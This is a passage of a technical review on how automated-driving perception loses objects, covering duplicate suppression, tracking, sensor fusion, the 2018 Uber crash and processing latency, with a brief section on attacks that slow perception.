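Newer detectors can learn to produce one box per object, which removes the need for NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, the best-known early example. DETR has a fixed number of slots, or *queries*, each of which can return one object or nothing. Training matches each true object to exactly one slot and counts any other slot that returns the same object as wrong. The network therefore learns to suppress duplicates internally by giving them low scores.

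Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Order Matters* that such detectors still produce duplicates in dense scenes. They added NMS to two of them on CrowdHuman and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false boxes. With a limit of 0.7, the scores fell from 46.5 to 46.2 and from 48.4 to 48.3, because NMS deleted real people as well as duplicates. With a limit of 0.8, both scores were 0.2 higher than without NMS. These detectors therefore gain little from NMS, but their modest scores show that removing it does not solve crowd detection.

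*DS-Det* (2025) tested its own detector and an older one, DINO, on images of crowded pedestrians. Neither uses NMS. Both returned a box for more than 99% of the pedestrians when even the lowest-scoring boxes counted. But their log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over cut-offs that allow between one false box per hundred images and one per image, was between 37% and 40%. Many of the pedestrians' boxes scored too low to pass a practical cut-off, which helps to explain why detectors miss people in crowds.

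This resembles the loss in ALFNet's results, and switching off NMS would not prevent it. According to *CrowdQuery* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025), crowds are also difficult for these detectors because the slots start out spread evenly over the image, and the network has to learn to concentrate them where people are close together.

Ultralytics' choices for YOLO26 show how close detection with and without NMS is. The model has two output stages, one that needs NMS and one that does not. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presented the NMS-free stage as the default. In a later *New Release* announcement, Ultralytics made the stage with NMS the default because its average precision is 0.6 to 0.8 points higher. *MDS-DETR* (2026) notes that several relatives of DETR are also more accurate with NMS, although its own detector does slightly better without it.

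*ROD-Dataset* (2026) tested detectors on street obstacles photographed from a pedestrian's viewpoint. One NMS-free model found the third-highest share of obstacles, and another found the lowest. These scores are averages, so they do not measure how many people each detector misses because someone else is close by. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) recommends reporting results separately by crowd density, occlusion and overlap, which would make these misses easier to see.

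### Running out of slots

A detector with 100 slots can return at most 100 objects, and it can start missing objects before an image contains that many. "End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers", the paper that introduced DETR, reports a test on images of a ten-by-ten grid filled with copies of one object, some of them covered. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but only 30 on average when all 100 were. According to the paper, such images are unlike the training data, so the drop may not be due to the slots alone.

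Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Query as Budgeting for Tiny Object Detection*, found a clearer case in aerial photographs. Of about 14,000 images, 26 contained more than 600 objects each, for a total of 24,692. With 600 slots per image, a detector can return at most 15,600 of these, so it must miss at least 37%. Average precision on these images was 23.4 with 600 slots and 29.9 with 1,500. Over the whole dataset it only rose from 35.0 to 35.1, so anyone looking only at the overall score would not notice the problem. Zhang and colleagues address this by varying the number of slots with the number of objects the image seems to contain.

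Detectors with NMS are similarly limited by a cap on the number of boxes. *GRAIN* (2026) warns that in crowded images, common objects can fill the list and push out rare ones. In *LVIS Challenge Track Technical Report 1st Place Solution* (2021), raising the cap from 300 to 1,000 increased the accuracy score from 40.4 to 43.5 for rare classes, but only from 44.4 to 44.9 for frequent ones. A street scene will seldom have 300 boxes above a cut-off of 0.25, so the cap matters less there than in aerial images or benchmarks with very low cut-offs.

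An Ultralytics *New Release* announcement says the cap on detections per image could leave crowded images "silently truncated" during testing. The software now raises its default cap to fit the number of labelled objects and warns users whose own cap is too low. It cannot make these checks in deployment, because there are no labels to count.

### Recording and passing on deleted boxes

Engineers can trace most of these losses if they keep the raw boxes. By default, Ultralytics exports YOLO26 so that it outputs all 8,400 candidate boxes, and the receiving software runs NMS. The other export options return a final list of at most 300 boxes, so a team that uses one of them cannot examine what NMS or the network's own suppression removed.

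With labelled test images, the team can find the cause of each miss. It first looks for a raw box that matches the missed person. If there is none, the network never detected them. Otherwise, the team applies the cut-off, NMS and the cap in turn and notes which step removes the last matching box. If that step is NMS, the team can also use Luo and colleagues' check for whether the box that caused the deletion belongs to someone else. This gives a separate count of misses for each step instead of a single miss rate.

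On the road, there are no labels, and 30 images a second would produce about 250,000 raw boxes a second. A practical log could therefore include only deleted boxes with a reasonably high score and record which step deleted each one. For NMS, it should also record the box that caused the deletion and the overlap between the two. In the earlier example, the entry would show a pedestrian with a score of 0.94, deleted by a neighbouring box at an overlap of 0.54. Most entries will be ordinary duplicates, but a high-scoring box deleted at an overlap just above the limit is worth checking.

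The detector could also send such boxes to the planner in a second list, like the one the earlier worksheet proposed for low-scoring candidates. In Huang and colleagues' test with perfect boxes, roughly 8,000 of the 9,249 people deleted at a limit of 0.5 would have survived at 0.7. A second list of the boxes between these limits would recover most of the deleted people, along with many duplicates. The planner could still count pedestrians from the main list alone. Sending every raw box would be unwise, partly because long lists take time to process.

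If the list is full and its lowest-scoring box is still above the cut-off, the cap may have excluded other objects, and the detector can report this to the planner with a simple flag. Missed detections are harder to trace in NMS-free detectors. The output may still include a low-scoring box for a missed person, but there is no record of whether the score is low because the network treated the person as a duplicate or because the person was hard to detect.

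## Objects lost in tracking and sensor fusion

A detector processes each image separately. In an automated vehicle, a tracker then links detections of the same object over time, and sensor fusion combines results from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Either step can lose a pedestrian the detector found.

### How a tracker confirms and deletes objects

A *track* is a record of one object, with its estimated position, speed and recent path. With each new frame, meaning one image or one lidar scan, a typical tracker goes through these steps:

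1. Predict where each tracked object should be by now, often by assuming that its velocity has not changed.
2. Match each prediction to a detection within a set distance, if there is one.
3. Correct the position and speed of every matched track.
4. Open a tentative track for every detection that matched nothing.
5. Confirm a tentative track, and send it to the planner, once the detector has found the object in at least M of N frames.
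6. Delete a track after a set number of consecutive frames without a match.

Confirmation keeps false alarms away from the planner. Suppose the rule is "3 of 5" and the detector has a 0.7 chance of finding a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance of confirming the pedestrian within the first five frames is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

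If a false alarm has a 10% chance of appearing in the same place in each frame, the tracker confirms it only 0.9% of the time. But if the detector finds a half-hidden pedestrian in 30% of frames, the tracker confirms the pedestrian only 16% of the time.

Confirmation also takes time. In the earlier crossing example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop, and a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead. At ten frames a second, the third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, by which time the car is 12 metres from the pedestrian. The car stops just in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in all of the first three frames, and the chance of that is 34%. If the detector misses the pedestrian once, the car hits them at about 11 km/h.

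Once a track exists, the tracker can predict a car's position for the planner when the detector misses the car for a few frames, but the prediction gets worse as the gap grows. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 metres per second squared just as the detector loses it, and the next detection comes 0.9 seconds later, the car will be 2.4 metres behind its predicted position and 5.4 metres per second slower than predicted. If the matching limit is 2 metres, the tracker opens a new tentative track for the car, and the old track continues at the wrong speed.

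A short deletion limit makes the tracker drop real objects, while a long one makes it keep the track of a car that has already turned off the road, and the vehicle may brake for a car that is no longer there.

### Misses that come in runs

If a detector misses an object in 30% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of nine misses in a row is $0.3^9$, or about 2 in 100,000. Now suppose that each miss makes the next one 90% likely. The chance becomes

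$$0.3 \times 0.9^{8} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13%, which is more than 6,500 times higher. The average miss rate can still be 30%, provided that a miss follows a detection only about 4% of the time. A test that counts misses in separate images would therefore give the same result for both detectors.

Runs of misses also make a real object less likely to be confirmed. With the same 90% figure, the chance that the "3 of 5" rule confirms it in its first five frames falls from 84% to about 70%.

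Whether misses occur in consecutive frames depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent, because the interference changes from frame to frame. If a car's surface reflects laser light poorly, the problem will recur in every frame.

### The stopped car ahead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Salay and colleagues wrote part of one for a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and detects it with lidar at ten frames a second. The tracker drops the car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash.

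The five frames come from a worst case. The vehicle is already braking when it loses track of the car 19.65 metres away, and the vehicle then accelerates. After 0.48 seconds, even its hardest braking can't prevent a collision. That braking is only 2.86 m/s², so a vehicle with stronger brakes could lose track of the car for longer and still avoid a collision.

The safety case counts any approach with at least 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the chance of a crash is at most

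$$\sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k}\, p^{k}\, (1-p)^{55-k}.$$

In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error. They estimated a combined rate of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Nearly 90% of that rate comes from the crowded scenes, mainly because a sample of 67 frames leaves so much uncertainty.

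The safety case assumes a stopped car every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h, so the bound allows about one crash every 125 hours. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives a target of fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours to match an average driver in Germany. The true crash rate could be far below the bound because many of the assumptions are pessimistic, but the assumption that misses are independent is optimistic.

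Suppose one stopped car in 100 is of an unusual type that the detector never finds, and the detector misses the others 4.2% of the time. The average miss rate is still 5.2%, but at least 1 approach in 100 now ends in a crash, which is 100 times the calculated bound. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, and they say such cars need a separate formula.

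*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the same safety case to a camera detector and avoids the problem by counting every missed detection of the car ahead as a crash. Its upper bound on the miss rate is 23%, which is too loose for deciding whether a vehicle is safe, because it would mean about 18 crashes an hour for a vehicle that encounters 80 stopped cars an hour.

A better test would count whole approaches, because each approach includes any run of misses that occurs during it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches contains a dangerous run, a team would need about 30,000 varied approaches without a dangerous run. Popov and colleagues model how long a hazard goes unnoticed, which also avoids multiplying the chances of a miss in each frame. For fast driving between intersections, they use an average of 0.8 seconds before the vehicle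 either notices the hazard or crashes. If these times follow an exponential distribution, about one in six lasts longer than 1.4 seconds, the length of 14 frames in the stopped-car case.

### Objects that only one sensor detects

Molloy and McDermid explain that manufacturers combine different sensors because each has weaknesses that the others can cover. A camera works poorly in low light, for example, whereas lidar supplies its own light. But the sensors will often disagree, so the fusion software needs a rule for handling disagreements.

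Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a radar and a lidar. Each has a 90% chance of detecting a real object and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. The table compares three rules for reporting an object to the planner.

| Sensors that must agree | Real objects missed | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

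The "any two" rule can discard an object that one sensor detects reliably. For example, if a pedestrian in dark clothing crosses an unlit road, the chances of detection might be 20% for the camera, 40% for the radar and 90% for the lidar. The rule would then report the pedestrian only 48% of the time. In more than 40% of cases, only the lidar would detect the person, and the rule would discard that detection. This is a silent omission, because the planner receives no sign that anything was discarded.

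Some systems use a neural network to combine the sensor data, with no explicit voting rule. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compared one such system, BEVFusion, with two that use lidar alone. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, they counted the following car tracks:

| System | Sensors | Phantom cars | Missed cars |
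|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | Lidar | 36,239 | 3,252 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 40,172 | 3,554 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3,440 | 3,865 |

Fusion removed about nine-tenths of the phantom objects, but the fusion system, BEVFusion, also missed the most real cars. Some of the extra misses may be due to the score threshold, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.1 for all three systems even though the systems' scores are not comparable. On a second dataset, BEVFusion missed fewer cars than AB3DMOT but more than CenterPoint.

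### Finding an object but losing its history

A vehicle can lack information it needs even after its detector finds a lost object again. This happened in the simulation from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (December 2025), described earlier, where 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision after the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds and returned as a new object. A tracker that kept predicting for nine frames, like the one in the stopped-car case, could have covered a gap that short.

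The same simulation also tested detections that kept switching on and off. In 52.4% of runs, the vehicle alternated between braking and accelerating. This alternation is a consequence to look for when applying the guideword "intermittent".

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report shows that the software kept detecting her but repeatedly discarded the history of her movement.

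| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
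| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test car's radar detected the pedestrian and estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history. After that, each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no fault throughout the trip.

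The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had built in a delay. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard and the human operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator during it. When the delay ended, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

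The delay was a serious flaw, but losing the pedestrian's tracking history took away more braking time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Even if the software had begun braking immediately, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph because the software limited how quickly braking could build up. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and moderate braking of 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 67 metres. By then, a tracker that kept her past positions when her classification changed would have had evidence that she was moving across the road.

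The operator was also distracted, streaming a television show on a phone and looking up only about one second before impact. Uber's system switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

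After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Which misses matter

Standard tracking scores don't distinguish a missed pedestrian in front of the car from a missed van parked across the street. One common score, MOTA, adds up misses, false alarms and mix-ups between objects, divides the total by the number of real objects and subtracts the result from 1. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also considers whether a missed object would come unsafely close to the vehicle. If so, the penalty depends on the likely impact speed and on whether the object is a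 vehicle or a more vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. A miss that would probably lead to a death reduces the collision score to zero.

Kaul and colleagues instead measure how hard the vehicle would have to brake. If it is closing on an object at speed $\Delta v$ from a distance $R$, and takes $t$ seconds to react, the necessary braking is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t)}.$$

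This version assumes that the other object keeps a constant speed, while the full measure also allows for its acceleration. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle needs to brake at 1.5 m/s² from 80 metres, 2.5 m/s² from 50 metres and 7.3 m/s² from 20 metres. The score for a miss is the highest value while the object goes undetected. Kaul and colleagues class scores below 2 m/s² as safe and those above 6 m/s² as an imminent danger.

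On nuScenes, between 70% and 84% of missed tracks were in the safe range. About 90% of the missed cars that appeared to require braking of at least 4 m/s² were not in the vehicle's path. The others, roughly 70 to 90 cars for each system, were about 2% of all the cars that system missed.

These figures support ranking misses by their consequences, but they probably understate the danger. Human drivers made the nuScenes recordings, and they could see the cars that the software missed. If a driver slowed for one of those cars, the calculated need for braking fell, but an automated vehicle relying on the software might have kept going. In one of the paper's examples, from another dataset, the software missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, yet the score peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles slowed and stopped. The published results cover only cars and trucks, so they provide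 no evidence about missed pedestrians. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases to investigate, not to certify that a vehicle is safe.

### The case for filtering

Engineers add confirmation rules and delays because braking for an object that isn't there can also injure people. In the December 2025 simulation, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. None of these runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7% of them the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. Most of the phantoms that caused braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so requiring an object to persist slightly longer would have filtered them out.

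Uber had reason to worry about its test vehicles being hit from behind. According to the NTSB, they had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 happened after the test vehicle braked unnecessarily.

A monitor that catches more dangerous misses can also raise more false alarms. In the tests in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the detector missed some object in roughly 40% of images but made a dangerous miss in about 0.5%. A monitor based on a neural network caught most of the dangerous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. The paper's own monitor raised false alarms on 3% but caught none of the dangerous misses.

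Filters can also remove an entire class of real objects. In January 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more. Ford did this because of the risk of false detections at long distances. Needless braking and hitting a stopped car are both particularly dangerous at that speed.

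NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. Three people died. The stopped car in San Antonio had no working tail lights or hazard lights, according to a witness cited by Newsday. In the Philadelphia case, NTSB named the driver's alcohol impairment, probable phone use and overreliance on the system as the cause, so the crash does not prove that Ford's filter was to blame. But the filter makes the system more dependent on an attentive driver at speeds that leave the least time to react.

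As with the weak detections discussed earlier, the planner could slow down gently for a tentative track and reserve emergency braking for confirmed ones. The tracker would then have to send the planner tentative tracks, marked as unconfirmed, as well as tracks that only one sensor supports.

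## Answers that arrive too late

An automated vehicle's planner runs in a loop, often ten or more times a second. If the detector is still processing the newest image when a cycle begins, its output is missing for that cycle, even if it is accurate when it arrives.

A late result can do more harm than no result if the planner treats it as current. If a cyclist is crossing the road at 5 metres per second, a position half a second old is wrong by 2.5 metres, and the cyclist may now be in the gap the planner has chosen to drive through. A pedestrian who stepped off the kerb during that half-second does not appear in the data.

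### Latency, deadlines and the age of data

*Latency* is the time between a sensor capturing an input and the component delivering its result. A *deadline* is the latest time at which the result is still useful, and *jitter* is the variation in latency from one result to the next. *Worst-case execution time* is the longest a computation can take on given hardware, for any input it may receive. Engineers can establish it only by analysing the software and hardware, because the slowest run in a test gives only a lower bound.

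The *age of data* is the time from when the sensor captures the input to when a consumer, such as a planner, uses the result. It is usually greater than the latency because the planner keeps using each result until the next one arrives. If a detector takes 100 milliseconds (ms) per image and then starts on the newest image, each result is 100 ms old when it arrives and almost 200 ms old when the next one replaces it.

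Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add the delay to the usual formula for stopping distance. For a car with speed $v$, maximum braking $a$ and latency $L$, it is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vL.$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, plus 2 metres for every 100 ms of latency.

The harm can rise much faster than the distance. Weng and Yun delayed a driving network's commands in a simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed at least 91% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms it completed at most 8% of routes and collided in at least 83% of runs. The network also issued commands less often in the slower tests, so the delay may not explain the whole drop. Another vehicle's performance could drop sharply at a different delay.

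### Why the delay varies

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022) made the standard early measurements in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*. They timed eleven models and algorithms that together cover most of a driving system: four object detectors, two lane detectors, a network that labels every pixel, two localisation methods and two path planners. For four of the seven neural networks, the slowest run took over 100 ms longer than the fastest. The lane detector LaneNet averaged 82 ms and finished within 160 ms in more than 95% of runs, but its slowest observed run took 340 ms. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 1.6 metres during an average LaneNet run and 6.8 metres during the slowest.

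These models and their hardware are now old, but the causes of the variation remain.

**Input content.** Some detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each one, so a busy street takes longer than an empty road. In Faster R-CNN, which works this way, post-processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects. For YOLOv3, which examines a fixed set of boxes, the correlation was 0.43. A shorter processing time can also be a bad sign. When Liu and colleagues added heavy artificial rain to the images, one lane detector's average time fell from 229 to 190 ms because it found fewer candidate lane markings to process.

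Non-maximum suppression compares candidate boxes with one another. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the running time of this step is roughly constant up to a certain number of boxes, then grows with the square of the number of boxes.

**Shared processors.** *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) timed a small image network on several chips. On an otherwise idle workstation graphics processor (GPU), the slowest run took 1.07 times the median. When another program shared the GPU, this ratio rose to 2.13.

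Chips slow down to cool off when they get hot. Que and colleagues set each platform's deadline at 10% above its median time. An overheated Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, missed 0.5% of its deadlines, and a GPU with a competing workload missed 4.5%.

**Queues between stages.** Liu and colleagues also built a prototype in which localisation, object detection and pixel labelling ran on one board, and a fusion step waited for matching results from all three. The gap between fused results averaged 773 ms and reached more than 10 seconds, which timing each task separately would not have revealed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres in 10 seconds.

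Much of this variation doesn't show up in averages. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, a 2026 paper on edge computers, reports that heavy storage use raised a network's average time by 21%, from 1.23 to 1.49 ms, while the time within which 99% of runs finished rose by 82%, from 1.28 to 2.32 ms.

### Newer measurements

Que and colleagues ran their network 100,000 times on each platform with the same input, so all the variation came from the hardware and its software. The slowest run took up to 4.4 times the median on a Jetson Orin and 23.6 times on a data-centre GPU. It took about 1.5 times the median on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a single task. The comparison favours the FPGA because it was running nothing else, while the data-centre GPUs were in shared machines.

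A test cannot establish the longest time a frame could take. For example, in three runs of a heavier workload on the FPGA, each 100,000 frames long, the slowest frames took 124, 133 and 169 ms. A team that stopped after the first run would have underestimated the slowest time by at least 45 ms. At ten frames a second, each run represents less than three hours of driving.

To prove a limit on processing time, engineers need the amount of computation to stay constant. Que and colleagues' full system, which builds a 3D map from six cameras, takes about 1.3 seconds per frame, and they achieved this for only 11.6 ms of that time.

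Recent models that plan a route directly from camera images can be slower still. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) measured average latencies of 1.7 and 5.1 seconds for two of them on a Jetson AGX Orin, and its speed-up method cut these to 0.9 and 3.7 seconds. *FactorDrive* (2026), a model that reasons in several steps before it chooses a path, averaged 3.46 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Its latency varied, partly because it generates more text in some situations than in others. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 69 metres in 3.46 seconds. Such a model produces a path instead of a single position, so part of its answer may still be useful when it arrives, but a faster system has to detect pedestrians in the meantime.

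### Scoring answers when they arrive

In a standard test, a detector can take as long as it needs, because the score compares its answer with the image it analysed. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed *streaming* evaluation, which compares the answer with the world as it is when the answer is in use. If result $\hat{y}_j$ becomes available at time $s_j$, the test at time $t_i$ takes the latest result available,

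$$\varphi(t_i) = \arg\max_j \{s_j : s_j < t_i\},$$

and compares $\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}$ with the true scene $y_i$. A slow detector therefore has to rely on its old answer for several images in a row.

Accounting for delay changes how detectors rank. On street video at 30 images a second, an accurate detector that took 700 ms per image had an average precision of 38.0 in the standard test but 6.2 in the streaming test. A fast detector that took 31 ms scored 6.0 in the streaming test because it worked on images at a fifth of their full width and height and missed small objects. The best streaming score, 12.0, came from a detector that took 57 ms. When Li and colleagues added a filter that predicts each object's movement, the best choice became a slower, more accurate version that took 93 ms, and the score rose to 17.8. A team that chooses its detector before designing the rest of the system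 may therefore choose the wrong one.

Waiting for a newer image can also help. If a camera captures an image every 33 ms and a detector needs 50 ms to process one, the newest image is already 17 ms old when the detector finishes its first. If the detector starts on that image at once, the result will be 67 ms old on arrival. If it waits 17 ms for the next image, the result will be 50 ms old. Waiting in such cases raised the streaming score from 12.0 to 13.0.

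*Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that a detector that finishes before the next image arrives is always one image behind. Within that limit, slowing the detector to make it more accurate doesn't lower its streaming score. But even one image of delay matters when objects move quickly. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. On driving data, perfect boxes that were 33 ms old scored only 72.96 out of 100. On recordings of birds and insects, the best ordinary detector scored 2.25, while one that learned to predict where objects would be when its answer arrived scored 20.95.

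*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended the method to 3D perception. However, according to *VSAS-Bench* (2026), most video benchmarks still feed a model images only as fast as it can process them, so they do not penalize slow models.

Streaming scores are limited as safety evidence because they depend on the hardware and average over all objects. A parked car seen from a stationary vehicle is in the same place half a second later, so averaging over a street full of parked cars can hide the effect of delay on the one moving cyclist.

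### Tolerating some late answers

Many control loops can miss an occasional deadline without harm. Engineers can express this tolerance as a *weakly hard* requirement, which allows at most $m$ misses in any $k$ consecutive cycles. With $m = 2$ and $k = 10$, the software records whether each of the last ten results was on time and reacts when it counts a third miss.

The window matters because an average can hide a long gap. A limit of 20% on average would allow 200 late results in a row if the next 800 were on time, whereas a limit of "at most 2 in any 10" never allows more than two in a row.

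The right numbers depend on the physics. In the earlier crossing example, the car needs 12 metres to stop and the pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead, which leaves a margin of two metres. At 10 metres per second and ten cycles a second, each miss uses up one metre, so two consecutive misses leave no margin and a third causes a collision. At 20 metres per second, each miss would use up two metres. Designers should also test the worst pattern the rule allows, such as two misses after every eight on-time results, because repeated short gaps can make steering or braking unstable.

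The total has to include misses of every kind. The tracker described earlier drops a car after nine frames without a match, whether the detector failed to find the car or found it too late, so seven failed detections followed by two late results would make it drop the car.

A low miss rate in a test is weak evidence that a system will keep to such a rule. Que and colleagues found that their FPGA missed 0.07% of its deadlines after a clean start but 0.67% after it had been busy. If misses were independent, the chance of three or more in a given window of ten would be about 4 in 100 million at the lower rate and 3,500 in 100 million at the higher one. The true chances will be higher, because heat and competing programs cause late results to cluster.

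### Responding to a late answer

Designers have five main options when a result is late. Each can leave the planner without information or give it false information.

| Response | How it can become silence | How it can become a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the late result | The planner has no new data for that cycle | The software fills the gap with an empty list |
| Reuse the last result | Objects that have just appeared are absent | Moving objects appear where they used to be |
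| Extrapolate from earlier results | Objects that have just appeared are absent | An object brakes or turns |
| Use a smaller model or stop early | The model misses small or distant objects | The model gives a less accurate class or position |
| Raise a watchdog fault | The planner has only a warning | The planner ignores the warning and follows its old path |

Dropping a late result works best if the system also stops the computation. In one set of tests by Liu and colleagues, the scheduler let late jobs continue, and running times varied more than under the other scheduling methods. Stopping late jobs would reduce this variation, but the detector would then process fewer images. If every image in a difficult scene takes too long, the detector may deliver no results until the scene becomes easier.

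Que and colleagues combined reuse, extrapolation and a watchdog, a timer that acts when a result is overdue. It republishes the previous map, shifted to allow for the car's own movement, and marks it as stale. In 300,000 frames of a test workload, the planner's input was never more than 10.2 ms past its 100 ms deadline. To estimate how stale maps affect detection, they used maps that were half a second old, which reduced the share of pedestrian map cells found from 14.8% to 11.6%. Fewer than one frame in 1,000 was late, so they calculated an average loss of only 0.003 percentage points.

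That average assumes that late frames are no more common in dangerous scenes than in others. It also gives little information about a pedestrian who first appears in a late frame and is therefore missing from the old map. The stale mark signals that the map may have such an omission, but this helps only if the planner responds, for example by slowing down. Que and colleagues acknowledge that the recall of 14.8% is far too low for a braking system.

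Smaller models give more up-to-date answers because they run faster, but they are less accurate. *RAMS* (2026) switches between three detectors according to how busy the computer is. Under heavy load, all five of its switching policies used the smallest detector at least 99% of the time. Their average latencies were about 4 ms, compared with 10 ms for the largest detector on an idle computer. If a crowded street causes the load, the system will use its least accurate detector when there are the most people to detect.

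Adjusting the amount of computation to the situation can avoid this. Weng and Yun used low-resolution images on most of the route and full resolution near traffic lights, where small details matter. This resulted in 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 at low resolution throughout. The system used simulator data to determine when it was near a light, and a real car would need an accurate map for this. *SlackDrive* (2026) instead adjusts computation to the time still available. In its tests, reducing computation barely changed the score in 53% of scenes and improved it in 19%.

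*Early exit* lets a network stop at an intermediate layer. Stopping once the network is confident saves time on easy images, but hard ones still take the full time, so the worst-case running time does not improve. If the network instead stops when time runs out, it can meet the deadline, but its answer may be less reliable and should carry a lower confidence score.

### Slowing perception on purpose

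An attacker can make an answer late without making it wrong. The general method is to alter the input so that some stage has more work to do, for instance by creating thousands of false candidate boxes for non-maximum suppression to compare. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, stress that slowing one stage does not necessarily make the whole system late. If a stage normally takes a share $f$ of the total time and an attack makes it $A$ times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

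$$1 + f(A-1).$$

If tracking takes 5 ms of a 50 ms process with a 100 ms deadline, an attack has to make tracking more than 11 times slower for the system to miss the deadline. In one attack the survey describes, tracking became 454 times slower on average, but the whole process became only 28 times slower. That was still enough to cause crashes in about 95% of simulated drives. If the vehicle had made a safe stop when its data became too old, the attack would have kept it from driving instead of making it crash.

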